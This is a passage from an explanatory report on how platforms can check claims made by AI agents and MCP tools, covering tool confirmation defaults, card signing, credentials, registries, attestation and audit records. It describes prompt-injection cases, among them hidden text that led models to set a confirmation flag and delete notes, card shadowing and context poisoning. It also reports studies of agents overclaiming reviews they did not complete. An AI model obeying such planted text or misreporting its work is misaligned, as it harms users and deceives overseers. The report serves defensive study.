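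They estimate that destructive tools behave as follows by default:

| What the server does | Share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| Neither asks for confirmation nor labels the tool as destructive | 70% |
| Labels the tool as destructive but doesn't ask | 20% |
| Asks for a confirmation that the model can give by itself | 8.9% |
| Asks the user, but goes ahead if the client can't pass on the question | 0.2% |
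| Refuses unless a person has approved | 0.5% |

So the server requests no confirmation for about 90% of destructive tools (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). The split between the first two rows is much less certain.

In the third row, the server typically refuses a call until the model repeats it with a setting such as `confirm=true`. The model can do this without involving a person, even though the setting looks like a safeguard. To test this, the researchers hid an instruction to delete a note in text that an agent would read. The hidden text didn't mention the setting, but models supplied it and deleted the note in 127 of the 169 attempted deletions.

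On the client side, Yao and colleagues traced what happens to an ordinary tool call in 41 open-source products: 25 applications and 16 toolkits that developers use to build agents. By default, 32 had no approval step, including 16 of the applications and all of the toolkits. Another 7 asked the user before ordinary calls. Codex CLI decided whether to ask based on the tool's annotations, and Qwen Code let a language model decide. In the other 39 products, labelling a tool as destructive made no difference to whether the user was asked.

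The researchers then paired each destructive tool in their sample with each of the 25 applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, the call would go through without enforced human approval. The share fell to 47.5% when they added seven closed-source products, including Claude Code and Cursor, whose behaviour they took from documentation. All these figures describe default settings, and a company can switch approval on.

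If every client asked the user about any tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive, the share without approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. But users would get many more prompts. For tools that looked destructive but turned out not to be, the share of pairs in which the user is asked would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools labelled as read-only or non-destructive, which also gives a first idea of how often annotations are misleading. When the researchers included tools that their search program had missed, the share was at least 10.6%. Some of these labels, such as the one on the marketplace's `place_order` tool, are correct under MCP's narrower definition of "destructive". Yao and colleagues would count that tool as destructive because it spends money.

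Language models did most of the classifying. Two human annotators checked 60 tools and agreed with the models' confirmation category for 58 of them. They also found that the models had labeled some reversible actions, such as renaming a project, as destructive.

### Asking a model what it can do

Instead of relying on files and labels, a platform could ask an agent's model whether it can do a task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked a range of models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Claude models showed some improvement.

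In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline each task in a series of nine. They earned $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure, and the researchers chose the tasks so that a model could solve about half of them. Even after seeing their results, all the models predicted that they would succeed more than half the time. Some, including the Claude Sonnet models, learned to accept fewer tasks and made more money. Barkan and colleagues concluded that the models' choices made sense given their estimates, but that the estimates were too high.

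The gap was wide on longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 100 software repairs that required changes to about four files on average. After an agent finished a repair, a second agent running on the same model reviewed the work and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
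|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates also did little to separate good repairs from bad ones. A standard measure of this is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The three models scored 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55. Estimates made before the work began scored slightly higher, at 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64, but with only 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

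The wording of the question affected the ratings here too. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewer to look for bugs first, it rated 45% of failed repairs as at least 70% likely to be correct, down from 72%.

A platform that records real outcomes can correct an agent's average estimate. If an agent predicts a 73% chance of success but succeeds 35% of the time, the platform can treat 73% as 35%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this kind of statistical correction brought the estimates closer to the true success rate than telling the model to look for bugs did. But the correction can't show which jobs will fail, because the original estimates contain almost no information about that.

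Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked on a task, but Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell in 97% of Claude's runs, whether or not the repair eventually succeeded. However, Barkan and colleagues questioned the model doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent to judge the work so far.

An agent's report of what it has already done can also be wrong. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents had to review sets of files and report back. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one assigned file unopened. In most of these runs (59% to 96%, depending on the model), its report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unopened files. If the purchasing agent reports that it compared all the approved suppliers, the furniture maker should check this against the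 log of the agent's catalogue searches.

These experiments mostly concern programming and document review, and they don't cover questions about permission, such as how much an agent may spend. Developers have also released newer models since Barkan and Kaddour ran their tests.

### The precedent of P3P

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) let websites declare in machine-readable form what they did with visitors' data, so that browsers could compare this with users' wishes. According to Hogan Lovells' *Carnegie Mellon study claims thousands of web sites misrepresent privacy settings*, the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, recommended P3P in 2002, but it never caught on.

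A site could also send a compact policy, a string of three- and four-character codes that summarised how it used cookies. Microsoft's Internet Explorer read these codes and then accepted, restricted or blocked the site's cookies.

*Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) found errors in the P3P compact policies of 11,176 out of 33,139 websites, or 34%. The software used in the study checked for invalid or contradictory codes. It could not check whether a well-formed policy was true, which would have required first-hand knowledge of each site's practices, so the share of policies that were wrong in some way was probably higher. An earlier paper, *P3P deployment* (Cranor, Egelman and colleagues), compared sites' full P3P policies with the privacy policies they wrote for people. Most pairs had discrepancies, and in some the two versions had completely different meanings.

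Some of the errors benefited the sites that made them. IAPP's *Experts say P3P lacks transparency* (2010) reports that many sites used a common loophole to get their cookies past Internet Explorer, whatever the user had chosen. Certification did not prevent errors. MediaPost reports that 134 of the sites with faulty policies had certificates from TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices.

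Agents' declarations create a similar incentive. A website could keep its cookies by sending acceptable codes, and a tool's developer can attract more calls by writing a good description. In both cases, software acts on the claim before a person reads it, and the format has no way to check whether the claim is true.

The 34% error rate can't be applied to MCP tools because it measures something different from the 9.93% reported for them. Leon and colleagues counted policies that were malformed or contradicted themselves. The nearest equivalent for MCP is Afsar's check for badly formed input schemas, which found no serious errors in 2,766 tools. The mismatches that Shi and colleagues found are in the meaning of ordinary sentences, so a simple format check can't detect them.

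Outsiders can also check some claims about agents that they couldn't check for websites, because many MCP servers have public source code, whereas a website handles its visitors' data on its own computers. This advantage may shrink, because by August 2026 half of the servers in the MCP registry were available only as online services, and their users can't confirm which code is running. Platforms can also enforce some of an agent's limits themselves, such as a cap on orders.

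Another advantage of tool descriptions over compact policies is that the model needs them to use the tool. If a description describes an input incorrectly, calls may fail, which gives the developer a chance to notice. Annotations and posture fields are more like P3P's codes, because an agent can work just as well when they are wrong.

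## Who or what can back up an agent's claims?

The marketplace needs more than the developer's word before it relies on a declaration. The furniture maker could sign its Agent Card, get a credential from an outside auditor, register the agent in a public log, or have its hardware report which software is running. These methods prove different things, and each requires the marketplace to trust someone.

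### Signing an Agent Card

Clients fetch Agent Cards over the network, often from companies they have never dealt with. Ghumare lists two attacks that the security company Palo Alto Networks has described. In shadowing, an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address, so clients send their tasks to the attacker. In context poisoning, the attacker hides instructions for the client's model in the card's descriptions.

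A2A has had a field for signatures since version 0.3, and version 1.0 settled exactly how to compute them. The furniture maker would sign the purchasing agent's card as follows:

1. Its software sets aside any existing signatures and drops optional fields that contain only default values.
2. It rewrites the rest in a canonical form, with the names in a fixed order and no optional spaces. JSON allows many spellings of the same content, and each would otherwise have a different hash.
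3. It signs the result with the furniture maker's private key and adds the signature to the card.

Each signature has a short header that helps clients check it:

```
{
  "alg": "ES256",
  "typ": "JOSE",
  "kid": "card-key-2026",
  "jku": "https://furniture.example/jwks.json"
}
```

The `alg` field names the signing method and `kid` identifies the key. The optional `jku` field gives an address where clients can fetch the public key.

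A supplier's agent that receives the card looks up the public key, confirms that it accepts the signing method, rebuilds the canonical text and checks the signature against it. If anyone has changed the address in the card, the check fails. It also fails on a genuine card if the two programs drop different default values.

AG2's *Card Signing*, a guide for a framework that developers use to build agents, explains that a signature stays with the card, whereas an encrypted connection protects it only on its way from the server. A client can therefore still check the signature when the card comes from a registry or from a copy saved last week.

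According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, A2A's specification lets developers sign cards and recommends, but does not require, that clients verify any signature present. If a client does only this, an attacker can get an altered card accepted by deleting its signature. In AG2, the client refuses every unsigned card once a developer turns on signature checking.

### What a card signature leaves open

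A valid signature shows only that the card was signed with a particular private key. To conclude that the furniture maker published the card, the supplier has to get the public key from a source it already trusts. If the supplier's software fetches the key from whatever address is in the header, an attacker can write a false card, sign it with a new private key and put the address of the matching public key in the header, and the signature will still be valid.

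Ghumare therefore has the client verify the signature first, then decide separately whether to give work to the organisation behind the key. Someone also has to decide what happens when the furniture maker loses its key. For a planned key change, AG2 lets a card have signatures from both the old and new keys, and accepts the card if either is valid.

The signed text can still be false. According to its card, the purchasing agent orders from the supplier with the best quotation. If it instead orders from the first supplier it finds, the signature remains valid. Signing also doesn't prevent context poisoning when the signer wrote the hidden instructions.

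An outdated card can also pass the signature check. The card has no standard field for an expiry date, so a client could receive an old copy listing skills the agent no longer has, and the signature would stay valid as long as the client accepted the key.

Signing also doesn't fully protect against an attacker who takes over the web server. AG2 lets a server change its card for each request and signs each version, so the server must be able to get signatures at any time. AG2 recommends keeping the signing key in a secret store or a separate key-management service. With a separate service, the attacker can't steal the key, but if the service signs whatever the server submits, it will also sign a false card.

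### Credentials from outside issuers

The marketplace may trust a security firm's findings more than the furniture maker's own description. The firm can issue its findings as a verifiable credential, a signed statement that anyone with the issuer's public key can check. Two related proposals, both called AgentFacts, would build agents' descriptions around such statements.

*AgentFacts* (Grogan, 2025) divides an agent's description into ten categories, including the underlying model, permissions, compliance and software components, and lets different authorities sign different categories. In the paper's example, a financial company adopts an agent that prepares regulatory reports. Three parties have signed the agent's description: its developer, a compliance consultancy that examined its knowledge of the regulations, and a cybersecurity firm that assessed its controls. Each signature records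 who signed, when, which sections they checked and how confident they were, so the company can see that the cybersecurity firm did not check the agent's knowledge of the regulations.

*Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025), which Grogan also co-wrote, describes the index of Project NANDA. The index holds a record of at most 120 bytes for each agent, with an identifier and the addresses of the agent's AgentFacts file. The file contains much of what an Agent Card does, plus performance figures, certifications and audits. Because the file is separate from the index, the furniture maker can update it without changing its index record.

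NANDA's format allows self-asserted and independently checked information in the same file. An index can certify an agent, or the agent's operator can certify it with an identifier that the operator controls. The capabilities field holds what the operator declares, and third-party audits of capabilities and security are optional. Raskar and colleagues want an authorised issuer to sign every file, but a signature on the whole file doesn't mean that the issuer tested every claim in it. The marketplace would have to find out who checked each field and how.

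The paper's example shows how easily a reader could miss this. It describes a translation agent provided by Salesforce, with a "verified" certification that Salesforce also issued. The certification dates from 15 March 2025 and the last audit from 1 April, so that audit can't have been the basis for it. The file names the auditor as "Capabilities Auditor v2.1", which sounds like a program, and gives the agent's performance score as 4.8, without a scale. Raskar and colleagues wrote the example to illustrate the format, so it isn't evidence of Salesforce's practices, but it does show that a file can follow the format and contain the word "verified" when no outsider has verified anything.

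### How far "verified" can be trusted

Grogan defines agent facts as metadata that trusted authorities have independently validated, and compares them to notarised affidavits. The comparison fits signatures better than facts, because a notary confirms who swore an affidavit but not whether it is true.

Raskar and colleagues also infer too much when they say signed credentials ensure agents cannot spoof skills. The signature stops an agent from inventing a credential or editing a real one, but how reliably the credential shows that the agent has the skill depends on how well the issuer tested the agent.

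Suppose 1,000 agents apply for a credential stating that they resist hidden instructions, and 100 of them don't. The issuer's test catches 80 of those 100 and passes all 900 agents that do resist. The issuer then signs 920 credentials, of which 20 (2.2%) are false. All 920 signatures are valid, so checking them doesn't help the marketplace find the 20 false credentials.

Raskar and colleagues would let clients require more than one audit, such as at least two independent ones. If a second issuer also misses a fifth of the bad agents, but its misses are unrelated to the first issuer's, about 4 bad agents get both credentials, making up 0.4% of the agents that hold both. If the second issuer runs the same test as the first, it will probably pass the same 20 bad agents, and the marketplace gains almost nothing. The marketplace therefore needs to know which tests the issuers ran as well as how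 many issuers signed.

The confidence levels in Grogan's signatures could carry some of this information. But he describes them as specific to each authority, so a platform can't assume that a score of 0.9 from one firm means more than 0.8 from another. A firm also may not know its own error rate.

### Revoking a credential

In November, the security firm discovers that its test was faulty. It can't recall the copies of the purchasing agent's credential already in circulation, but it can mark the credential as revoked in a status list it publishes. The marketplace can check that list before relying on the credential.

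Raskar and colleagues promise revocation in under a second. The revocation list can be updated that quickly, but the marketplace learns of the change only when it next checks the list. They also propose credentials that last less than five minutes, which would limit the delay even for a platform that never checks the list. To keep such a credential current, the issuer would have to sign a new one at least 288 times a day. Each would repeat the issuer's old finding, since no firm can retest an agent every five minutes.

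Somebody also has to tell the issuer when something changes. If the furniture maker adds a PDF reader to its agent, the issuing firm has no reason to revoke the credential until it hears about the new tool. A credential that names the exact version it covers at least lets the marketplace notice the difference.

### Who would accredit the issuers?

Anyone can create a key and start signing credentials, so NANDA proposes "trust zones", in which a company, industry or region decides which issuers to recognise and how they revoke credentials. Zones can agree to accept each other's issuers, and each client can keep its own list or use issuers' reputation scores. Raskar and colleagues leave some basic questions open, including whether agents may update their own metadata and what minimum rules would prevent abuse and "trust inflation".

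Grogan expects competition to keep authorities careful, because companies that want verification would choose those with a good record and careless ones would lose customers. This assumes that the customer wants a strict examination. The furniture maker chooses the issuer and benefits from passing, while the marketplace suffers if the credential is wrong. An issuer with an easy test might attract more business until its mistakes became public. TRUSTe certified websites whose privacy codes contained errors that software can detect.

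An accrediting body could publish the required tests, inspect issuers' work and withdraw accreditation from those that perform badly. Neither AgentFacts paper names a body that does this for agents.

### Registering an agent with the Agent Name Service

The furniture maker might also change a claim after a dispute and deny having made the old one. A registry with a public log makes this difficult.

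Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026) propose such a registry in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, an Internet-Draft from April that was due to expire on 15 October unless they renewed it. They worry that an impostor whose website resembles a supplier's could trick a company's payment agent into sending it $50,000, and that a genuine supplier could pass a security audit and then quietly change its model.

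The furniture maker would register the purchasing agent in these steps:

1. It submits the agent's domain, version number and network address, and requests an identity certificate. It can add a description of the agent, such as the contents of its Agent Card.
2. The registration authority checks that the furniture maker controls the domain, for example by asking it to publish a particular value there.
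3. The authority obtains an identity certificate for a name that includes the version, such as `ans://v1.4.0.agents.furniture.example`. It also obtains an ordinary web certificate for the domain, or checks one that the furniture maker already has.
4. The authority writes the registration into a public log, with a hash of the description if there is one.
5. The authority sends the furniture maker its certificates, and the furniture maker publishes records in the domain name system (DNS) that point to the log entry.

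The authority also fetches any linked description files and compares their hashes. Nobody tests the agent at any stage. Courtney and colleagues compare the authority to a notary and say it establishes only who an agent is. They leave audits and reputation to other organisations, and list the accreditation of issuers as future work.

Registration is limited even as proof of identity. The impostor controls the lookalike domain, so it could pass the domain check and register too. Not every registration includes a separate check of the company's legal identity. A payment agent that looked only for a valid registration could still send the $50,000 to the wrong company, unless it knew the supplier's real domain or required a legal identity check.

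An unannounced change of model is also hard to detect. ANS requires a new version number and registration for every change to an agent's software, but the company that runs the agent has to submit them. The draft's monitoring services compare the DNS records and published descriptions with the log but don't examine the running software, so a supplier that replaced its model without changing its description would pass. As Courtney and colleagues say, ANS proves which version someone declared and when. They leave checks on the running software to future work.

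Clients can choose among three levels of checking. Bronze covers the web certificate, Silver adds a comparison with signed DNS records, and Gold adds a check of the log. The level describes what the client checked, so a dishonest agent can still pass the Gold checks.

Other registries follow a similar pattern. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, by Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), many of them at the China Internet Network Information Center, also describes three levels of authentication, based on certificates, a log and signed DNS records. The paper names false capability claims as a risk, but all three levels concern identity. Its prototype registers an agent in 58 milliseconds on average, which leaves no time to test what the agent can do.

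GoDaddy, which sells domain names and employs the ANS draft's first author, has built its own registry. Its *Building trust at internet scale* presents validating signed DNS records as one link in its chain of protection. But under the draft, the registration authority only warns a company whose domain lacks such signatures, and registers the agent anyway.

### How the log exposes later changes

ANS uses a Merkle tree, a structure that summarises a whole log in one hash. With four entries, A to D, it looks like this:

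```
              root
            /      \
       h(AB)        h(CD)
       /   \        /   \
    h(A)   h(B)  h(C)   h(D)
```

The log's software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, is left. The operator makes a checkpoint by signing the root together with the log's size. If anyone edits entry C, h(C), h(CD) and the root all change.

To prove to the marketplace that entry C is in the log, the operator sends h(D) and h(AB). The marketplace hashes C, combines the result with h(D), combines that with h(AB), and checks that the final hash matches the signed root. For a log of n entries, this inclusion proof needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ hashes, or 20 for a million entries and 30 for a billion, so checking an entry takes little computation even in a large log.

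A second kind of proof, a consistency proof, shows that a later version of the log contains the earlier one unchanged. Suppose that in March the furniture maker registers a description in which it promises human approval for orders above €400. In November, after a costly mistake, it persuades the log's operator to replace the entry with one without that promise. The operator can build a new tree around the false entry, but can't produce a consistency proof between the March root and the new one.

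This works only if somebody has the March root. Otherwise, the log's operator could rebuild the tree unnoticed, much as someone with full control of BIAN's record could recalculate its hashes. The operator could also show one log to the marketplace and another to an investigator. ANS's main remedy is to publish the root on a distributed ledger that neither the registration authority nor the log's operator controls. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that the protections fail if the authority and the operator collude, and their draft allows one organisation to be both.

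The log preserves false claims as well as true ones. Such a record still helps an investigator, because the furniture maker can't deny having made the promise about approval. The log may contain only a hash of the description, so the investigator also needs a copy of the text.

### Attestation and its roles

A registry records which version the furniture maker declared, while attestation is meant to show which version is running. Strictly, attestation is signed evidence about a computer's software, usually rooted in the hardware. Many authors use the word more loosely. The ANS draft calls the registration authority's signed record an "attestation badge". *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) applies the word to statements ranging from an agent's signed assertion about itself to evidence from hardware. A platform that receives an "attestation"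 should find out which kind it is.

The IETF's architecture for the strict kind is called RATS (Remote Attestation Procedures) and appears in its document RFC 9334. It assigns these roles, which the purchasing agent's case could fill as follows:

| Role | In the example | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The computer running the purchasing agent | Produces signed evidence about its software |
| Endorser | The maker of its processor | Vouches for the key that signs the evidence |
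| Reference value provider | The agent's developer | Publishes the hashes of approved versions |
| Verifier | A checking service | Compares the evidence with those hashes |
| Relying party | The marketplace | Decides what to do with the result |

A run might go like this:

1. The furniture maker starts the agent in a protected area of the processor. As the software loads, the hardware records a hash of each part, such as the operating system, the agent's code and its settings.
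2. The marketplace sends the agent a random number, so that nobody can reuse old evidence.
3. The hardware signs the hashes, the random number and the public key that the agent uses for this connection.
4. The agent sends this evidence to the verifier. The verifier uses the processor maker's endorsement to confirm that the signature comes from genuine hardware, and compares the hashes with the published ones.
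5. The verifier signs a result saying that the computer loaded version 1.4.0 with the approved settings.
6. The marketplace applies its own rules. It might let the agent place orders, or only search the catalogue.

This solves part of the lying endpoint problem. Malware that altered the agent's code before the code loaded would change a hash. An infected machine also couldn't pass off a healthy machine's evidence as its own, because the evidence contains the healthy machine's connection key.

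The marketplace now has to trust the processor's maker, the verifier and whoever published the approved hashes. An attacker who extracts a signing key from a processor can use it to sign false evidence. Where the verifier may be compromised, Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest evaluating the evidence again using reference values from an independent source.

The source of those values matters even if everyone is honest. If the furniture maker wrote the agent and published the hashes, and nobody else has read the code, a match shows only that the furniture maker is running its own program. If an auditor has examined the code and published its hash, a match also shows that the program is the one the auditor examined.

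### What attestation does not measure

A hash identifies software but doesn't show what it will do. An auditor can partly work that out for an ordinary program by reading its code, but a model's hash covers a file of numbers, and no one can tell from those numbers how the model will respond to a catalogue entry it hasn't seen before. A dishonest supplier could hide an instruction in an entry and take over the purchasing agent without changing any hash.

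Attestation can still make other evidence more useful. In the purchasing agent's posture report, the testers had used version 1.3.0, but the agent ran 1.4.0. If an auditor's credential includes the hash of the tested version, the marketplace can compare that hash with the attested one. It would notice the mismatch even if the furniture maker had forgotten to change the version number.

For many agents, the largest gap in the evidence is the model. Suppose the agent's code runs on the furniture maker's computer but sends each prompt to a model provider's servers. The evidence can show which code is making the request, and perhaps which address it is configured to contact, but not which model answers. If the provider replaces the model, the evidence will stay the same. To close the gap, the provider would have to produce evidence about its own servers, and the verifier would have to check that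 too. The same applies to tools that run on other companies' MCP servers.

The hardware also measures only what the developer has arranged for it to measure, usually when the software starts. The evidence doesn't cover a system prompt that the agent loads from a database later, or a tool that an engineer connects while the agent is running.

Even a harmless change, such as a bug fix, produces a new hash, so the verifier will report a mismatch for a sound agent until the developer publishes the new hash as an approved value. Developers who update their agents daily would have to publish new values every day.

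### Records of what the agent did

An agent can run approved software, have good credentials and still order the wrong thing. Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a person who asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the person ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without linked records, the person can't tell which of the three agents was at fault.

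Their Internet-Draft of September 2026 proposes four types of record. Maria's €500 task could produce these:

| Record | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Instructions, replies and approvals | Maria asks the agent to restock screws for at most €500 |
| Authorization transition | Changes in what an agent may do | The agent gains the right to place orders up to €500 |
| Delegation | Authority that one party passes to another | The agent lets a sub-agent spend €300 |
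| Action | Operations on other systems | The sub-agent orders €300 of screws |

All four records share a task identifier, and each can refer to the event that led to it, so an auditor can trace the €300 order back to Maria's request and work out which permissions were in force at the time. The draft's field names are still placeholders.

These records are stronger evidence than an agent's own account because several parties write them. Maria's software records her request, the agent records its decisions, and the marketplace records the order as it arrived. If the agent's record shows an order for €300 and the marketplace's shows €480, the auditor can start with that discrepancy. Kühlewind and Birkholz want the service that stores the records to be separate from the agent, since an agent's records about itself can't settle a dispute with someone else. They also allow agents to keep their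 own stores and exchange records, but say this requires more trust in whoever runs each agent. The store can also enter important records in a public log and attach attestation evidence, or note that the evidence was missing.

The marketplace can then compare the furniture maker's claims with the records. According to the agent's card, the agent compares quotations, so the records should contain searches or messages involving several suppliers before each order. According to the posture report, a person approves every order above €400, so each such order should have an approval record before it. If an approval record is missing, either nobody approved the order or the record was lost, and the furniture maker has to explain which.

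A clean record gives only limited support to an agent's claim that it stays within its limits. If the agent has placed 300 orders and none broke its limits, the marketplace can be 95% confident that the true rate of violations is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 orders without a violation. Both figures assume that the orders are independent and that future orders resemble past ones. The second assumption is weaker if the agent gets a new model or system prompt, and it fails if an attacker plants a hidden instruction.

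The draft is about establishing what happened after the fact, and leaves open whether platforms could use the same records to stop an order in progress. Kühlewind and Birkholz also say that it doesn't help if a service refuses to record what it received or if all the parties collude, and that it doesn't address the alignment of the model behind the agent. For some promises, nobody else has records that could show whether the agent kept them. For example, only the furniture maker would have records of its agent deleting confidential price lists.

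The table shows what each kind of backing can add to the claims a platform might receive:

| Claim | Card signature | Third-party credential | Registry with a public log | Attestation | Operating records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the agent | Which key signed the card | The issuer's check of the company | Who controlled the domain | Nothing | Which account acted |
| Which version is running | The developer's word | The version that the issuer examined | The version declared, and when | The parts measured at loading | Only what any attached evidence shows |
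| What the agent can do | The developer's word | The issuer's tests or judgement | What the developer claimed, and when | Whether it is the version someone tested | Results of past tasks |
| What the agent may spend | The developer's word | Strong if the issuer grants the permission, as with an access token | What the developer claimed, and when | Nothing | The limits granted, and whether past orders kept to them |
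| How secure the agent is | The developer's word | The issuer's judgement on the date of the audit | What the developer claimed, and when | Measured settings, such as a sandbox | Past approvals and recorded violations |
| That the agent deletes price lists | The developer's word | The issuer's audit of the process | What the developer claimed, and when | Whether the approved deletion code loaded | The furniture maker's own records |

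## What should a platform do with a claim it cannot check?

Even with signatures, credentials and attestation available, the marketplace will receive many claims with nothing to support them, such as the furniture maker's promise to delete price lists. The marketplace can't check that promise, but it can consider what the furniture maker gains by making it.

A company gains by overstating its agent's abilities when it wants other agents to choose that agent, and by overstating the agent's safety when it wants a platform to admit it. It may also gain by understating the agent's abilities to the platform, because an agent that runs code looks riskier than one that doesn't. The furniture maker could therefore exaggerate an ability in the Agent Card it shows to suppliers and play down the same ability in its report to the marketplace.

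### Claims that buyers can verify

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which sellers know more than buyers about a product. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may leave a box unlabelled or state a minimum, but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples later. A buyer who reads "at least six apples" should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written seven and charged more. The buyer should presume that an unlabelled box is empty. The seller foresees this and states the exact number.

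Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal data about a product but can't misreport it. The buyer does best by assuming that the salesman withholds only very unfavourable data, and the salesman then does best by disclosing everything. Economists call this unravelling. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) explains that the firm with the best news discloses first, which makes the other firms' silence look worse, so the firm with the next-best news discloses too, and so on.

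Something similar could happen with agents. Suppose a trusted security firm tests whether agents resist hidden instructions and gives each one a signed certificate stating its failure rate. A developer with a 1% rate would send its certificate to the marketplace. A developer with a 3% rate would then send its certificate too, to avoid being mistaken for one with a 20% rate.

Most claims about agents are harder to check than a count of apples. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. Many skill descriptions in Agent Cards are closer to the doctor's claim.

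### Claims that nobody can verify

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who knows something that the receiver doesn't and can send any message about it. It shows that when the two sides' interests differ, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies. The sender reveals more when their interests are closer.

For example, suppose an agent's reliability, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The marketplace wants to grant access equal to θ, but the furniture maker wants θ + b, where b measures how far their interests differ. Each side dislikes too much access as strongly as too little. The furniture maker can report "low" or "high", and the marketplace grants access equal to the average reliability in that range.

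If a is the dividing line, "low" brings access of a/2 and "high" brings (1 + a)/2. A furniture maker whose agent is exactly at the line must be indifferent between the two, so the access it wants lies halfway between them:

a + b = ½ [a/2 + (1 + a)/2]

a = ½ − 2b

With b = 0.1, the line is at 0.3. An agent reported as "high" could have any reliability from 0.3 to 1, and a more detailed report would not be believable. With b = 0.01, the furniture maker could credibly report which of seven ranges its agent's reliability falls in. Once b reaches 0.25, the line falls to zero, everyone reports "high", and the marketplace learns nothing. The same happens when a company wants as much access as possible regardless of how reliable its agent is.

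*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies claims that fall between these cases, which a company can falsify at a cost. A contract can create that cost by setting a penalty. If a false claim is worth €2,000 to the furniture maker and the marketplace would discover it one time in ten, the penalty has to exceed €20,000 to make lying unprofitable. The marketplace could be far less likely to discover a false promise about deleting files on someone else's computer.

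### Which claims to believe anyway

The marketplace can usually believe details that both sides need to be accurate. If the furniture maker's card lists the wrong network address or file type, the furniture maker's own agent loses work.

A platform should also trust an admission of risk more than a reassurance. The furniture maker has little reason to invent an unresolved incident or to report that its agent followed hidden instructions in 6 of 200 tests. But the marketplace should treat the admitted risk as a minimum, because the furniture maker may have left out a worse test. The marketplace also has to consider which answer helps the furniture maker. "This agent cannot run code" sounds like an admission of weakness, but it makes a cautious platform more likely to accept the agent.

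The marketplace doesn't have to believe anything if the furniture maker asks it to reject orders above €500, because the checkout can enforce that.

Admissions will dry up if platforms punish them, for example by refusing every agent with a reported incident.

### Silence as the worst case

The marketplace should not assume the worst about every blank field, as Milgrom's buyer would. Duke University's teaching slides (2025) list two conditions for unravelling: the audience knows that the discloser always has the information, and disclosure costs nothing. Agents often meet neither condition, because many developers have never run a security test and testing costs money.

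Suppose 100 developers apply to the marketplace, and a quarter of their agents would fail a standard test. Only 40 developers have run the test, with 30 passes and 10 failures. The 30 whose agents passed send their results, which the marketplace can verify, and the other 70 send nothing. Those 70 include the 10 known failures and about 15 untested agents that would also fail, so the failure rate among them is about 36%, compared with 25% among all applicants. But refusing all 70 would turn away about 45 agents that would pass in order to keep out about 25 that would fail.

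The rule does more damage if developers can invent results. The 10 whose agents failed could then claim a pass and get in, while the marketplace would refuse the 60 who truthfully said they had no results.

Silence can also be innocent when it is unclear what the audience wants, as the CLS Blue Sky Blog title suggests. One platform may want a person to approve every order, while another may dislike the delay. A developer that doesn't know which kind of platform it is dealing with may leave the field blank, whether or not a person approves its agent's orders.

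Assuming the worst works better for facts that every developer must know and the platform can check later, such as which company runs the agent. It also works when the consequence is mild. For example, the Model Context Protocol treats an unlabelled tool as destructive by default, but a client that follows this default only asks the user an extra question.

People tend to be too trusting in practice. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders disclosed good information and withheld bad information, as the theory predicts. But many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what the senders withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. A platform may not get such feedback, since it can take months to learn that a claim was false.

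Language models also judge such claims inconsistently. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) compared how much information ten models disclosed when told without proof that their environment was secure and when given a valid attestation that it was. Seven models disclosed more with the attestation, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which disclosed more than twice as much. The other three, including GPT-4o, disclosed less. GPT-5.2 responded almost as strongly to the unverified claim as to the attestation. If a marketplace lets a model weigh the evidence, switching models could change its admission policy, so fixed rules are safer. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) similarly argues for mechanisms that work independently of the model, citing research on the limits of relying on a language model alone for security.

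### Screening Agent Cards with SECCARD

A platform that can't check whether a claim is true can still check its wording for manipulation. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, who collected the 310 public Agent Cards, built SECCARD, a program that does this before an orchestrator's model reads a card. It looks for three broad kinds of manipulation: attempts to influence which agent the orchestrator selects, misleading accounts of what an agent can do, and tricks that hide either of these from a checker.

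SECCARD works in three steps:

1. It checks that the card has the required fields.
2. Fixed rules search for warning signs, such as invisible characters, unsupported performance figures and skills that don't fit the agent's stated purpose. Each sign adds points, and the total determines whether the rules rate the card benign, suspicious or malicious.
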